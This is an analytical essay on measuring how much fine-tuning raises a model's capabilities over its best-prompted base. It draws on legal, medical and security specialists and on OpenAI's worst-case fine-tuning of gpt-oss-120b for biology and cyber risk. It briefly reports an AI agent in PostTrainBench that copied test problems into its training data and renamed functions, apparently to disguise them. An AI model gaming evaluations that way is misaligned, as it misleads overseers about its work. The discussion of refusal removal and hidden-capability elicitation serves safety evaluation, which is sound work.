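All four cells have at least one entry, so you can't infer an entry's column from its row. The evidence for the right-hand column is weaker because Tenet's gain on contracts is one task and Kimi K2.6's is four, and a larger test might change either result. A small gain may also reflect a small effort. Fireworks called its method for Kimi K2.6 the simplest it could think of, so those 4 points are a lower limit on what fine-tuning could add.

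### Whether specialists fall behind, and whether private data helps

Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor addressed the question of overtaking, arguing that specialists have historically fallen behind as soon as newer generalists came along. They added that earlier specialists that seemed to match the leading models had often matched only the previous generation.

The legal cases mostly support the view that general models overtake specialist ones. According to Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS*, an investor research report, Harvey scrapped an earlier fine-tuned legal model after generalists such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 beat it on Harvey's own benchmark. Tenet has probably fallen behind too. In November 2026, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first on a revised version of LAB, with 27.1 percent of tasks fully passed. Kimi K3, without further training, scored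 12.9 percent. Vals did not list Tenet, and scores on the revised test aren't comparable with earlier ones. But if Tenet kept its 9-point advantage over Kimi K3, it would score about 22 percent, behind five other models.

Newer generalists don't always score higher, however. Claude Fable 5.2 fully passed only 5.0 percent of tasks on the same list and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 9.2 percent, so both were behind even the version of the older Kimi K3 that had no legal training. A specialist is overtaken only if some new generalist does better at the specialist's task, and a buyer can't assume that the newest model will.

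The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because the specialist stays fixed while newer generalist models replace older ones. As competing models improved, Harvey replaced its fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 with a fine-tuned version of the next Kimi model. The history of specialists being overtaken shows that a particular specialist has a short commercial life, but not that fine-tuning the next base model would add less. A short commercial life also doesn't make a specialist any less dangerous if misused.

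The columnists also suggested that Bridgewater's advantage might last because it rests on private judgements that outside models can't learn. This too is mainly a claim about overtaking, and nobody has had time to test it yet. Thinking Machines found that GPT-5.4 was only marginally more accurate than GPT-5.2 on the six tasks, which gives the claim some support. But two versions of one company's model are weak evidence of a trend, and much stronger general-purpose models have come out since.

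Generalist models may eventually learn the private judgements too. Bridgewater's experts put much of their own judgement into written prompts, which raised the generalists' scores from about 50 percent to the mid-70s, most of the way to the specialist's 84.7. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor themselves noted that the big AI companies are hiring professionals to supply such expertise for training.

On the other hand, the tests give Bridgewater an advantage that may last, because they measure agreement with its own investors. A generalist model could get better at assessing financial news and still lose points where its answers differ from theirs. This advantage is specific to tests of one firm's preferences. The success of a cyberattack doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so a developer can't assume that private data would matter in the same way for a dangerous skill.

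Private data also bears on headroom, because data is part of the fine-tuning budget b. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, the company's own version of the article, credits its investors' labels, "not merely public financial text", for the result. Bridgewater had first bought labels from outside vendors, but models trained on them did badly because many of the labels were wrong. It then trained a model on the vendors' labels, found the documents where the model's output differed from the label, and sent only those to its investors to correct. This suggests expert labels raised the fine-tuned score, but we can't tell by how much because the companies published no score for the model trained on the vendors' labels.

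Large gains don't always require private data. Harvey trained Tenet on public legal documents, synthetic examples and work by paid experts, without any customer data, and still gained 9 points. When private data helps, a company can use it again on the next base model. If Bridgewater's advantage lasts, it may be because the company keeps its labels and retrains, even if a generalist soon overtakes the model it built in June.

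## Measuring the starting point fairly

Headroom is the difference between two scores, so an error in the starting score distorts it as much as an equal error in the final score. Uncertainty about the starting score is the main reason Bridgewater's gain could be anywhere from 6.5 to 40 points.

Testers never observe S(M) or F(M, b) directly. They observe the best scores they managed to reach, which we can write as Ŝ and F̂. The headroom they report is

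F̂ − Ŝ = H(M, b) + (S − Ŝ) − (F − F̂).

The term S − Ŝ is the capability that testers missed in the base model, and it inflates the reported headroom. The term F − F̂ is what better fine-tuning would have added, and it lowers the reported headroom. People who build a specialist have more reason to maximize its score than its base model's, so published gains can easily include a large S − Ŝ.

Some of the clearest evidence of this comes from medicine. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) compared ten medical language models and two medical vision-language models, which take images as well as text, with the general-purpose models their makers had started from. Most of the makers had continued pretraining these base models on medical text, chiefly research articles from the public database PubMed. Of the nine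 earlier papers that introduced the twelve specialists, three had not compared the specialist with its base, only two had even partly allowed for the choice of prompt, and none had checked whether the gain could be due to chance.

### The same weights, and the best prompt for each model

The starting score has to come from the exact weights that the specialist's makers started from, and models with similar names can have different weights. Meditron-7B, one of the medical models, started from Llama-2-7B. BioMedGPT-LM-7B started from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a version that Meta had already trained to hold conversations. Comparing BioMedGPT-LM-7B with plain Llama-2-7B would therefore measure the effect of Meta's conversational training as well as the effect of the medical text.

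Even a correctly matched pair can differ in more than medical knowledge. Clinical-Camel-70B's training data included ordinary chatbot conversations, while its base, Llama-2-70B, had no training in following instructions. With no worked examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel beat its base on seven of eight sets of questions about clinical notes, by about 20 points on some of them. Jeong and colleagues caution that such gains may be overestimates, because a base model without instruction training may not reliably give a usable answer.

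Prompts need to be chosen as carefully as weights, because language models are sensitive to small changes in layout, and the layout that suits one model rarely suits another. For each model and each set of questions, Jeong and colleagues drew up 11 prompt formats and 10 sets of three worked examples. They tried all 110 combinations on up to 500 separate practice questions, then used the most accurate one for the real test. Choosing the combination by its score on the test itself would overstate S, because the highest of 110 scores would be partly luck.

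The winning formats often differed in ways that wouldn't matter to a human reader. On one set of questions, Clinical-Camel did best when the word "Question" was between double asterisks, and its base model, Llama-2-70B, did best when three hash marks came before it. Yet the choice of prompt could reverse a result. When each model used its own best prompt, with three worked examples, Clinical-Camel beat its base on none of the medical-knowledge tests and lost on 36.4 percent of them. When both models used Clinical-Camel's best prompt, it won on 54.5 percent and lost on none.

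The way testers collect answers can matter just as much. BioMedGPT-LM-7B scored lower than its base model on every set of clinical-note questions when both could write freely, because it often refused to answer or produced irrelevant text. When both models could choose only among the answer letters, it scored higher in half of the comparisons and lower in 37.5 percent. *No Second Run* (2026) recommends scoring a base model under several protocols, meaning ways of running and marking a test, and taking the highest score. This fits the definition of S(M). The fine-tuned model has to be scored the same way, or the comparison will be biased toward the base model.

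### Test questions in the training data

A model may also score well because its training data contained the test questions. If they were in the fine-tuning data, F̂ is too high and so is the reported headroom. If they were in the base model's original training data, Ŝ is too high, and the headroom may look smaller than it is.

Jeong and colleagues handled this mainly by leaving out compromised comparisons. The three Med42 models had been trained on every medical-knowledge dataset in the study, so the team tested them only on clinical notes. Clinical-Camel had been trained on part of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, so the team excluded it from that test. In one of the image datasets, some questions appeared in both the training and test sets, and the team deleted the duplicates.

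Whoever does the fine-tuning can search the training data for test material. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning in different words. Searching only for identical text is too weak. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites earlier research in which such searches missed paraphrased test questions, and in which models picked up test material from other datasets derived from the test.

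The base model's original training data is much harder to check, because developers rarely publish it. A tester can instead use questions written after the model's training ended, or questions that have never been public.

### Telling a real difference from chance

The two models in a comparison answer the same questions, so a good significance test counts only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, give no evidence about which model is better.

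In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a medical version of it, UltraMedical, whether a term in a patient's record was medical jargon. Over 2,990 questions, the general model was right on 368 that UltraMedical got wrong, and UltraMedical was right on 197 that the general model got wrong. McNemar's test compares these two counts. If the models were equally good, the 565 disagreements would split roughly evenly, with about 282 each way and a standard deviation of about 12. A count of 368 is seven standard deviations above that, so chance can't explain the general model's lead of nearly 6 points.

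The test doesn't show why the general model did better. Of the 368 questions that only UltraMedical got wrong, 367 were ordinary terms it labelled as jargon. It may have started answering "jargon" too often without losing any medical knowledge. Keng and Sun also acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of medical training from other details of how UltraMedical's makers trained it.

Jeong and colleagues used a different method, the bootstrap. They drew a random sample of test questions, allowing repeats, until they had as many as in the original test, and calculated the difference between the two models on that sample. They did this 10,000 times. They counted a win for the medical model if the middle 95 percent of the differences lay entirely above zero, a loss if it lay entirely below zero, and a tie otherwise.

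A tie is weak evidence that fine-tuning added nothing. Suppose a base model and its fine-tuned version disagree on 20 of 100 questions, and each is right on 10 of them. The measured gain is zero, but the 95 percent interval runs from about −9 to +9 points. Someone trying to show that a specialist is better should look at the bottom of that range, but a developer making an inability argument has to consider the top, because a true gain of 9 points might push the model past the threshold. Small tests therefore unfairly favour the developer if "not significant" is treated as "no gain".

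### Ten medical models against their own bases

Jeong and colleagues tested the models on 22 sets of text questions, eight of them drawn from clinical notes, and on eight sets of questions about medical images. The table shows how often the medical models beat, tied with and lost to their own base models.

| Questions and conditions | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no worked examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
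| Medical knowledge, three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, no worked examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical images, no worked examples | 6.3% | 75.0% | 18.8% |
| Medical images, three examples | 6.3% | 81.3% | 12.5% |
| Medical knowledge, after fine-tuning both on the task | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning both on the task | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |
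| Medical images, after fine-tuning both on the task | 16.7% | 66.7% | 16.7% |

The medical models did worst on clinical notes with three examples, but that result rests on few comparisons. Notes in five of the eight datasets were so long that most models had no room left for examples. That left ten models and three datasets, and the medical models won 8 of the 30 comparisons, tied 5 and lost 17. An earlier version of the study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024), covered only seven language models and no clinical notes, and reported a win rate of 12.1 percent.

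The team then repeated the analysis with two common shortcuts. They chose the prompt to suit only the medical model, and they counted any higher score as a win, however small the difference. With no worked examples, the medical models' win rate rose from 9.0 to 74.2 percent on medical knowledge, from 28.0 to 60.0 percent on clinical notes, and from 6.3 to 62.5 percent on images. The models and questions were the same as before, so a high win rate can come entirely from how the testers set up the comparison.

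The last three rows of the table are easy to misread. Here Jeong and colleagues took each medical model and its base, fine-tuned both on training questions for the task, and compared them again. On medical knowledge the medical models came out ahead by an average of 1.6 points. If M′ is the medical model made from base M, this figure is

F(M′, b) − F(M, b).

The 1.6-point figure measures how much the earlier medical text still helps once both models have practised the task. It is not the headroom of M, which is F(M, b) − S(M), so it is not evidence that fine-tuning adds only 1.6 points. The study suggests that the headroom for training on the task itself was large. Before that training, neither the general nor the medical models did consistently well on clinical notes. Afterwards both did well at every size, and 90.7 percent of the comparisons were ties, so the medical text had added little.

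Jeong and colleagues also mention that Llama-3-8B, a general model from 2024, outscored older medical specialists on a public leaderboard, including BioMistral-7B and a model with 70 billion parameters. Yet BioMistral was the only medical language model that improved on its own base in medical knowledge both with and without worked examples. With three examples, it won 46.2 percent of its comparisons and lost none. BioMistral's medical training had worked better than anyone else's, but the model started from a weak base, so someone who knew only the leaderboard would wrongly conclude that the training had failed.

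These results may not extend to other data, tasks, model sizes or training methods. Almost all the specialists were trained mainly on PubMed, and general-purpose models often are too, so many of the base models may already have been trained on the same articles. Private or newly created data might add more. All the questions had fixed answers, so the results don't cover tasks such as writing a treatment plan. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and the task training used LoRA or similar methods, which can fall short of full fine-tuning. Most important, the comparisons without task training measure what continued pretraining adds, usually on public text. Reinforcement learning or supervised training on a dangerous task might add far more, so a developer can't use the low win rates to argue that further training would add little to an open-weight model's capabilities.

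### When the base model is unfamiliar with the task

Even a good prompt may not fully prepare a model for an unfamiliar kind of test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) distinguish this problem from contamination, since a model can practise answering multiple-choice questions, for example, without seeing the ones in the test. Such practice is legitimate, but it makes comparisons misleading when one model has had more of it. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, those dating from after November 2023 led older ones by about 7 points on a general knowledge test and 19 on school mathematics. When the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same practice material, the lead disappeared.

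*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) applies this idea to specialist models and their base models. Suitable practice material is hard to find for many tests, so the paper introduces a form of reinforcement learning that needs only one question with a known answer. The model first practises on that question until it learns what a proper answer looks like. It then trains on the test questions without their answers. It attempts each question 32 times, and the training rewards attempts that match the most common answer.

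Wang and Heckel tested whether training on a test's questions, with the answers hidden, gives a model an unfair advantage. They trained several models on half the questions in one test and scored them on both halves. The scores were nearly the same.

Wang and Heckel then compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics, with models that other researchers had fine-tuned from it to reason better. In the published scores, the fine-tuned models led the base by 27.07 points on average. After Wang and Heckel gave every model the same brief practice on the task, the average gap nearly vanished, and the base beat several of the fine-tuned models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead. Its makers had used distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one, and Wang and Heckel suggest that this can produce gains that practice on the task does not.

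A Llama model with 3 billion parameters had a published score of 0.6 percent on a set of competition problems, against 50.0 percent for its fine-tuned version. After the brief practice, the base model scored 40.5 percent and the fine-tuned version 46.3 percent, so the gap shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8. The base model surely had some mathematical ability already, since it reached 40 percent with so little help.

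Two details complicate the finding. The scores from before the practice come from other researchers' papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the later ones themselves, so differences in test conditions may explain part of the change. That could be why the fine-tuned Llama's score fell. More importantly, the practice changes the model's weights. By the definitions used here, the improved score of the base is not S(M) at all but F(M, b) for a very small budget b. What Wang and Heckel showed is that

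F(M, large b) − F(M, small b)

was close to zero for most of these models, while F(M, small b) − S(M) was large. The headroom was real unless a better prompt could have produced the same improvement, which they didn't test. But most of it cost almost nothing to obtain. On a very small model, the practice took less than two hours.

Unfamiliarity can hide ability in specialised fields as well. On a test in which models diagnose patients from their medical records, the same method raised Google's small Gemma-3-1B from 21.9 to 42.3 percent. It raised MedGemma-4B, a medical version of a larger Gemma model, from 69.4 to 86 percent, so even a model with medical training had been underperforming. But without the initial practice question, one model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93 percent of cases, because the method rewarded unanimous answers whether or not they were right. Wang and Heckel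 also warn that majority voting doesn't suit writing code, so the method may be of little use for measuring a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

### MedGemma and Gemma, with and without documents

Access to information also affects the starting score. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) asked models to write the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses, studies that combine the results of earlier research. A panel of three AI judges scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 against the original. The models included Gemma 27B and its medical counterpart, MedGemma 27B.

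| What the model received | Gemma | MedGemma | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The title only, with step-by-step reasoning | 1.77 | 2.17 | 0.40 |
| Summaries of all the right studies | 2.58 | 2.72 | 0.14 |
| Five search results per query | 2.37 | 2.68 | 0.31 |
| Ten search results per query | 2.31 | 2.46 | 0.15 |

Given only the title, MedGemma scored significantly higher than Gemma (p = 0.004). When both models were given the right studies, the lead shrank to 0.14 and was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). Giving Gemma the documents, without medical training, raised its score by 0.81, about twice as much as medical training did.

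S(M) is the best score without changing the weights, so Gemma's proper starting point on this test is 2.58. The best MedGemma score is 2.72, so the gain is 0.14. A tester who gave documents to MedGemma but not to Gemma would wrongly report a gain of 0.95.

Ha and colleagues conclude that outside material largely cancels the benefit of medical training. Their results support this when the model receives exactly the right studies. With five search results per query, which could include irrelevant studies, MedGemma still led by 0.31, though they did not report a significance test for this lead. Medical training may therefore help more when the model has to separate useful documents from useless ones, as it usually would in practice.

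The study also shows that the number of test items matters. People with medical or biological training marked 20 of the 81 meta-analyses. Working from titles alone, they put MedGemma 0.43 points ahead, slightly more than the AI judges did. With so few items, however, this lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.20).

### Drawing out an ability and adding one

Many of the gains above seem to come from abilities the base model already had, while others come from teaching it something new. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two kinds of gain can look identical in an ordinary test, because a model with a hidden ability and a model without it may both start with the same low score and improve with training.

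They propose to tell them apart by counting how much usable information the model absorbs from the training data. Just before the model trains on each example, the researcher records how surprising the model finds the correct answer. If the model gives that answer a probability p, the surprise is −log₂ p bits, so an answer with a probability of one half costs 1 bit and an answer with a probability of one quarter costs 2. The researcher adds up these figures over all n examples, then subtracts the surprise that the finished model would still show on n new ones:

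EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L.

Here ℓᵢ is the surprise at example i, L is the finished model's average surprise on new examples, and EDL stands for excess description length.

Suppose two models both start with a surprise of 2 bits per answer and finish at 0.1 bits after 1,000 examples. One drops to 0.1 bits after the first example because it needed only a hint about what the task was, so its EDL is 1.9 bits. The other improves steadily throughout, averaging 0.95 bits above its final level, so its EDL is about 950 bits. The second model had far more to learn, even though both models have the same scores before and after training.

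*Bits That Count* reports that drawing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform equally well, and sometimes takes only a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training between 10 and 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of the millions or billions in a model, recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and that training tens of thousands recovered 95 percent.

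Whether a gain of the first kind should count depends on why someone is measuring it. A scientist testing whether a training method improves reasoning should not credit the method with ability the model already had. Wang and Heckel are right to call such gains artefacts for that purpose.

A developer who argues that a model can't do a dangerous task has to count any gain that the original evaluation missed. Suppose a model scores 40 on the task with a plain prompt, 60 with a good one and 65 after fine-tuning, and the threshold is 62. The better prompt raises the starting score, which cuts the headroom for fine-tuning from 25 points to 5, but the fine-tuned model still scores 65 and is over the threshold. If the threshold were 55, an attacker could exceed it with the better prompt alone.

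Hidden ability is in one respect the more worrying kind, because it is easy to unlock. Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources may be able to do it, whereas teaching a model something new requires more data and effort. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) observe that people have sometimes drawn abilities out of models long after release, when an open-weight model can no longer be recalled.

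Some of these gains don't make a model more dangerous. A model that learns to put its final answer in the required box scores higher on the test but is no more useful to a criminal, who could have read the answer anyway. The developer still can't rely on the original evaluation, which marked correct answers wrong because of their format and so understated how dangerous the model already was.

Refusals raise a similar problem. A model that declines to answer a dangerous question scores zero even if it could answer correctly. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways for developers to bring out a model's abilities: prompting a "helpful-only" version, which isn't trained to refuse, and fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task. Training away refusals adds no knowledge, but it changes the weights, so the resulting score counts as F(M, b) at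 a small budget. For an open-weight model, that score is also a more realistic starting point than the released model's score, since almost any serious attacker would begin by removing refusals.

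## Fine-tuning hard enough to find the gain

A fair starting score removes one of the two errors in a headroom estimate. The other error is F − F̂, the capability that better fine-tuning would have added. Testers can fall short of F(M, b) in many ways, but they can exceed it only by luck or by letting test questions into the training data. Putting too little effort into fine-tuning therefore tends to make a model look safer than it is. For example, Bridgewater's first round of training scored 11 points lower than a better method later did with the same base.

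### What testers have to decide

The result depends first on whose budget the testers assume. Money is the easiest part of a budget to state, but it may not be what limits an attacker. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They add that it is unclear how hard it is to obtain suitable training data. A budget should therefore specify data and skill as well as dollars.

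Testers also have to pick a training method, and no method is best everywhere. On the finance tests described earlier, continued pretraining on plain news made LLaMA-7B slightly worse, while training on the tasks added 21 points. F is the best score within the budget, so testers should try several methods and keep the one that works best. They can't try everything, because even one standard method, as Casper and colleagues note, varies in how fast the weights change, how long training lasts and what the data contains.

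An attacker can let the model search the web or run programs, so a test without tools may miss much of what it can do. Casper and colleagues describe a model that could answer questions about biological threats when given a document containing the answer, even though its developers had filtered material on the subject out of its training data. Testers should give the model the same tools before and after training, for the same reason that Gemma and MedGemma needed the same documents.

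They also need three separate sets of tasks: one for training, one for deciding when to stop and which version to keep, and one for the final score. Deciding when to stop is hard because a score levels off when a particular method can't improve the model any further, even though another method might.

### Headroom as a curve over budgets

A larger budget can't lower F, because someone with more money can always choose to spend less. If b₂ is at least as large as b₁ in every respect, then

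H(M, b₂) ≥ H(M, b₁) ≥ 0.

A single headroom figure is one point on this curve, and the shape of the curve matters too. If most of the gain comes from the first few dollars, almost anyone can get it. The testers haven't found the maximum gain if the score is still rising at the largest budget they tried.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) provides enough data for a rough curve. In the study, AI agents, which write and run code on their own, fine-tuned four small open models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each model separately for each of seven tests, covering maths, science, coding, tool use, creative writing and health advice. For each pairing of model and test, an agent had ten hours on one graphics processor (about $30 of computing time) and could choose its own data and methods.

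| What was done to the four models | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training, plain prompt | 7.5 |
| No training, worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| One hour with an AI agent | about 10–12 |
| Ten hours with the best AI agent (March 2026) | 23.2 |
| The developers' own fine-tuning, typically thousands of processor-hours | 51.1 |

The one-hour runs scored lower than the untrained models did with worked examples. Headroom can't be negative, so those runs show only that the agents trained the models badly. The best ten-hour result was 5 points above prompting, while the developers' own versions were 33 points above it. A tester who relied on the best agent would have found less than a sixth of the gain the developers had already achieved.

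Even 51.1 is a lower limit, because the developers were training for general use. An attacker who wants a single skill can sometimes do better with far fewer resources. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 percent on the tool-use test, where Google's own fine-tuned version scored 67. The comparison also slightly favors prompting, because the trained models were given no worked examples on six of the seven tests.

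Rank and colleagues also varied the time limit. One agent's scores levelled off after about five hours, while another's kept rising up to the ten-hour limit. Both agents trained the same base models, so the plateau reflected the first agent's limits. A developer who sees scores level off can't assume that the model has reached its limit.

Testers also need to guard the final test from the agents. An audit of later runs flagged 23 cases of contamination. In one, an agent copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions, apparently to disguise them. Cheating like this makes F̂ too high, so a company's specialist looks better than it is. In an inability argument, the same error is conservative because it overstates what the model can do.

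### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI assumed a far larger budget when it tested gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. For that test, Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker who could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing time. At the rental prices that Rank and colleagues assume, a million dollars buys more than 300,000 processor-hours, about a sixth of the 2.1 million that OpenAI reports for the model's original training.

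The team trained one version of the model for biology and another for cybersecurity, using the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Both versions could browse the web, and the cybersecurity version could also run programs. The team did no such training for AI self-improvement, the third area OpenAI tracks, because it judged the model far from the High level there and assumed, without measuring it, that extra training would add little.

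Fine-tuning substantially improved the model on many of the biology tests. The table compares the result with the scores of human experts.

| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge | 63% (80th-percentile expert); 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
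| Fixing errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median expert); 54% (expert consensus) | Below both |
| Fixing errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below the experts |

Debugging protocols remained the model's main weakness. The team had noticed this in early experiments and added training aimed at it, but the model still fell short of the experts.

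### Fewer refusals and greater ability

Some of the improvement in biology came from the model no longer refusing to answer. To separate this from a gain in ability, the team also tested a version trained only to stop refusing. If R is that version's score, the headroom splits into two parts:

F − S = (R − S) + (F − R).

R − S is the gain from fewer refusals, and F − R is the gain from further training.

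On the long written answers, the released model scored zero because it always refused. According to OpenAI, the versions that no longer refused could all put together information about every stage of creating a biological threat, so much of the rise on this test counts toward R − S. The starting score of zero is also doubtful, because the team used special prompts to get past rival models' refusals but scored gpt-oss as released. Similar prompts might have raised its score.

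The other biology tests in the table are mostly harmless questions that the model rarely refused, so fewer refusals can't explain much of the improvement on them. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the overall gain in biology to fewer refusals and to web browsing. The released model could already browse, so whatever browsing adds without training belongs in S, and only the gain from learning to browse better counts as headroom.

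### A small gain in cybersecurity

Neither source of improvement helped much in cybersecurity. The released model never refused the test tasks, and browsing turned up useful information only 4 percent of the time. The team trained the model on easier capture-the-flag challenges, used a separate set to decide when to stop, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. Fine-tuning raised the professional score by less than the margin of error. According to OpenAI, this left the model 3 points behind o3, a closed OpenAI model. Without hints, every model scored zero on five simulated networks that required carrying out a whole attack.

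Wallace and colleagues found that most failures had little to do with cybersecurity. The model managed its time badly, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. It had already been trained extensively to work independently, so the researchers weren't surprised that practice on security challenges added little.

They then tried other approaches, including supervised fine-tuning and having the model choose among several possible next steps. None added more than 4 points. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. An attacker looking for flaws in a private copy of some software might manage that many, but hundreds of attempts on a live system would be hard to hide.

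These results cover only the methods the team tried, with the data it had, so they don't prove that fine-tuning can't make this model better at hacking. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more varied data or more elaborate agent software might have added more, and that further pretraining might have improved skills that depend on knowledge. Some of their error margins were several points wide, so they could have missed a gain of that size. A test on which every model scores zero can also miss improvement, because a model can get much better at the early steps of an attack and still never finish one.

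Outside reviewers, including the evaluation groups METR and SecureBio, made 22 recommendations on the method, and OpenAI acted on 11. For example, it added a test using unpublished protocols, which could not have been in the model's training data. OpenAI declined to use stronger agent software in all the tests because it expected limited gains. That expectation may be right, but the decision leaves part of F − F̂ unmeasured.

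### How gpt-oss compared with other models

Wallace and colleagues asked how gpt-oss compared with existing models and, separately, how much its scores could rise with stronger elicitation. The BloombergGPT story conflates these two questions.

On OpenAI's own tests, the fine-tuned model was generally behind o3. It roughly matched o3 on average in four further biology tests run with SecureBio. The comparison with o3 is relevant to an inability argument because OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of High capability. The reasoning is that

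F̂(gpt-oss) ≲ S(o3) < T.

This gives the scores a meaning they don't have on their own. But the argument fails if OpenAI was wrong about o3, or if better fine-tuning would have put gpt-oss well above o3.

Small differences between the fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 mean little. Wallace and colleagues put gpt-oss one point ahead on the multiple-choice laboratory questions. OpenAI's model card puts o3 ahead, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* gives the margin as 1.2 points. The team tested a near-final version of gpt-oss for the study and the released version for the model card.

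The fine-tuned model was usually the best of the open models of the time, but rarely by much. It beat DeepSeek's R1 by about 3 to 5 points on the SecureBio tests, and on most of OpenAI's own biology tests at least one rival came close. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rivals, because it lacked the capacity to fine-tune them all. It therefore compared F̂ for its own model with, at best, S for the others. This exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, which was small even so, and that makes the finding that releasing it would add little to what existing open models could do fairly convincing. The comparison doesn't measure how dangerous the rivals could become with fine-tuning.

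### Open-weight releases in 2026

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. Thinking Machines has since become an exception, with a fine-tuning study of its Inkling models that it described in July 2026. The testing that DeepSeek's December policy requires measures only S.

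Practice therefore falls short of what researchers recommend. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues called worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. They also want developers to consider other ways of modifying a model, such as merging it with another or editing its weights directly. F as defined here excludes these methods, so even a perfect estimate of F could understate the worst case.

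There is no standard procedure for adversarial fine-tuning either. Casper and colleagues warn that results from different laboratories are hard to compare, and that developers could game the tests with superficial safeguards. Until a standard exists, a claim that a model "passed" means little unless it states the budget, methods and tools used.

### Large gains on harmless tasks

The small cybersecurity gain for gpt-oss does not predict the gain on other tasks, even closely related ones. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) describes a model that finds sensitive or malicious material in documents. It is a version of Qwen 3.5 27B, an open model, fine-tuned with LoRA on about 78,000 examples. The base and fine-tuned models classified the same 1,000 documents with the same detailed instructions.

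| | Base model | Fine-tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category, of 7 | 86.3% | 95.0% | 8.7 |
| Correct subcategory, of 51 | 19.0% | 48.2% | 29.2 |

The larger gain reflects fairly shallow learning. The base model often invented subcategories that weren't on the list, and Dobrovolskyi concludes that fine-tuning mainly taught it to stick to the listed labels. That is useful to a company sorting its files, but it doesn't show that the model became much better at recognizing threats. Worked examples in the prompt might have taught the base model some of the labels without fine-tuning. The main test may also overstate the specialist's performance, since the same person created the test's synthetic documents and the training data.

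A second test, with 500 documents from public sources, showed a similar gain in categories, from 86.6 to 93.8 percent. But on medical transcriptions, which Dobrovolskyi had left out of the training data, accuracy fell from 100 to 82 percent. The fine-tuned model labelled the other 18 percent as personal information, which suggests that its training didn't always carry over to unfamiliar documents.

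In the same study, the specialist beat the best commercial model tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (level with Claude Sonnet 4), by 15 points on categories. That gap overstates the headroom for fine-tuning, because the untrained Qwen model already beat Opus 4 by 6 points.

In *Enhancing Fitness Intelligence through Domain-Specific LLM Post-Training*, Zhao, Yang and Jiang (2026) trained Qwen3-8B for fitness coaching with continued pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. Its score rose 5.2 points on one professional certification exam, from 51.6 to 56.8, and 8.9 points on another, from 69.6 to 78.5. They advertise improvements of 10 and 13 percent, which are relative to the starting scores.

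Gains on the second exam varied widely by topic. The model gained 18 points on organization and administration but less than 1 point on running a training programme, where it already scored 90. Gains could also vary between the steps of a dangerous skill. If an attacker is stuck on one step, the room for improvement on that step matters more than the average across steps.

### Better methods for the same base

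Fine-tuning methods improve after a model's release, so the same budget can add more capability. The four small models that Rank and colleagues used show this, because other researchers have kept testing new agents on them with the same time limit and hardware. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports the two most recent scores in the table.

| Who or what did the fine-tuning | Average score | Gain over prompting with worked examples (18.1) |
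|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released September 2025) | 9.9 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (released November 2025) | 17.1 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (tested by March 2026) | 23.2 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (tested by November 2026) | 36.2 | 18.1 |
| A team of agents running on GLM-5.2 (November 2026) | 39.0 | 20.9 |

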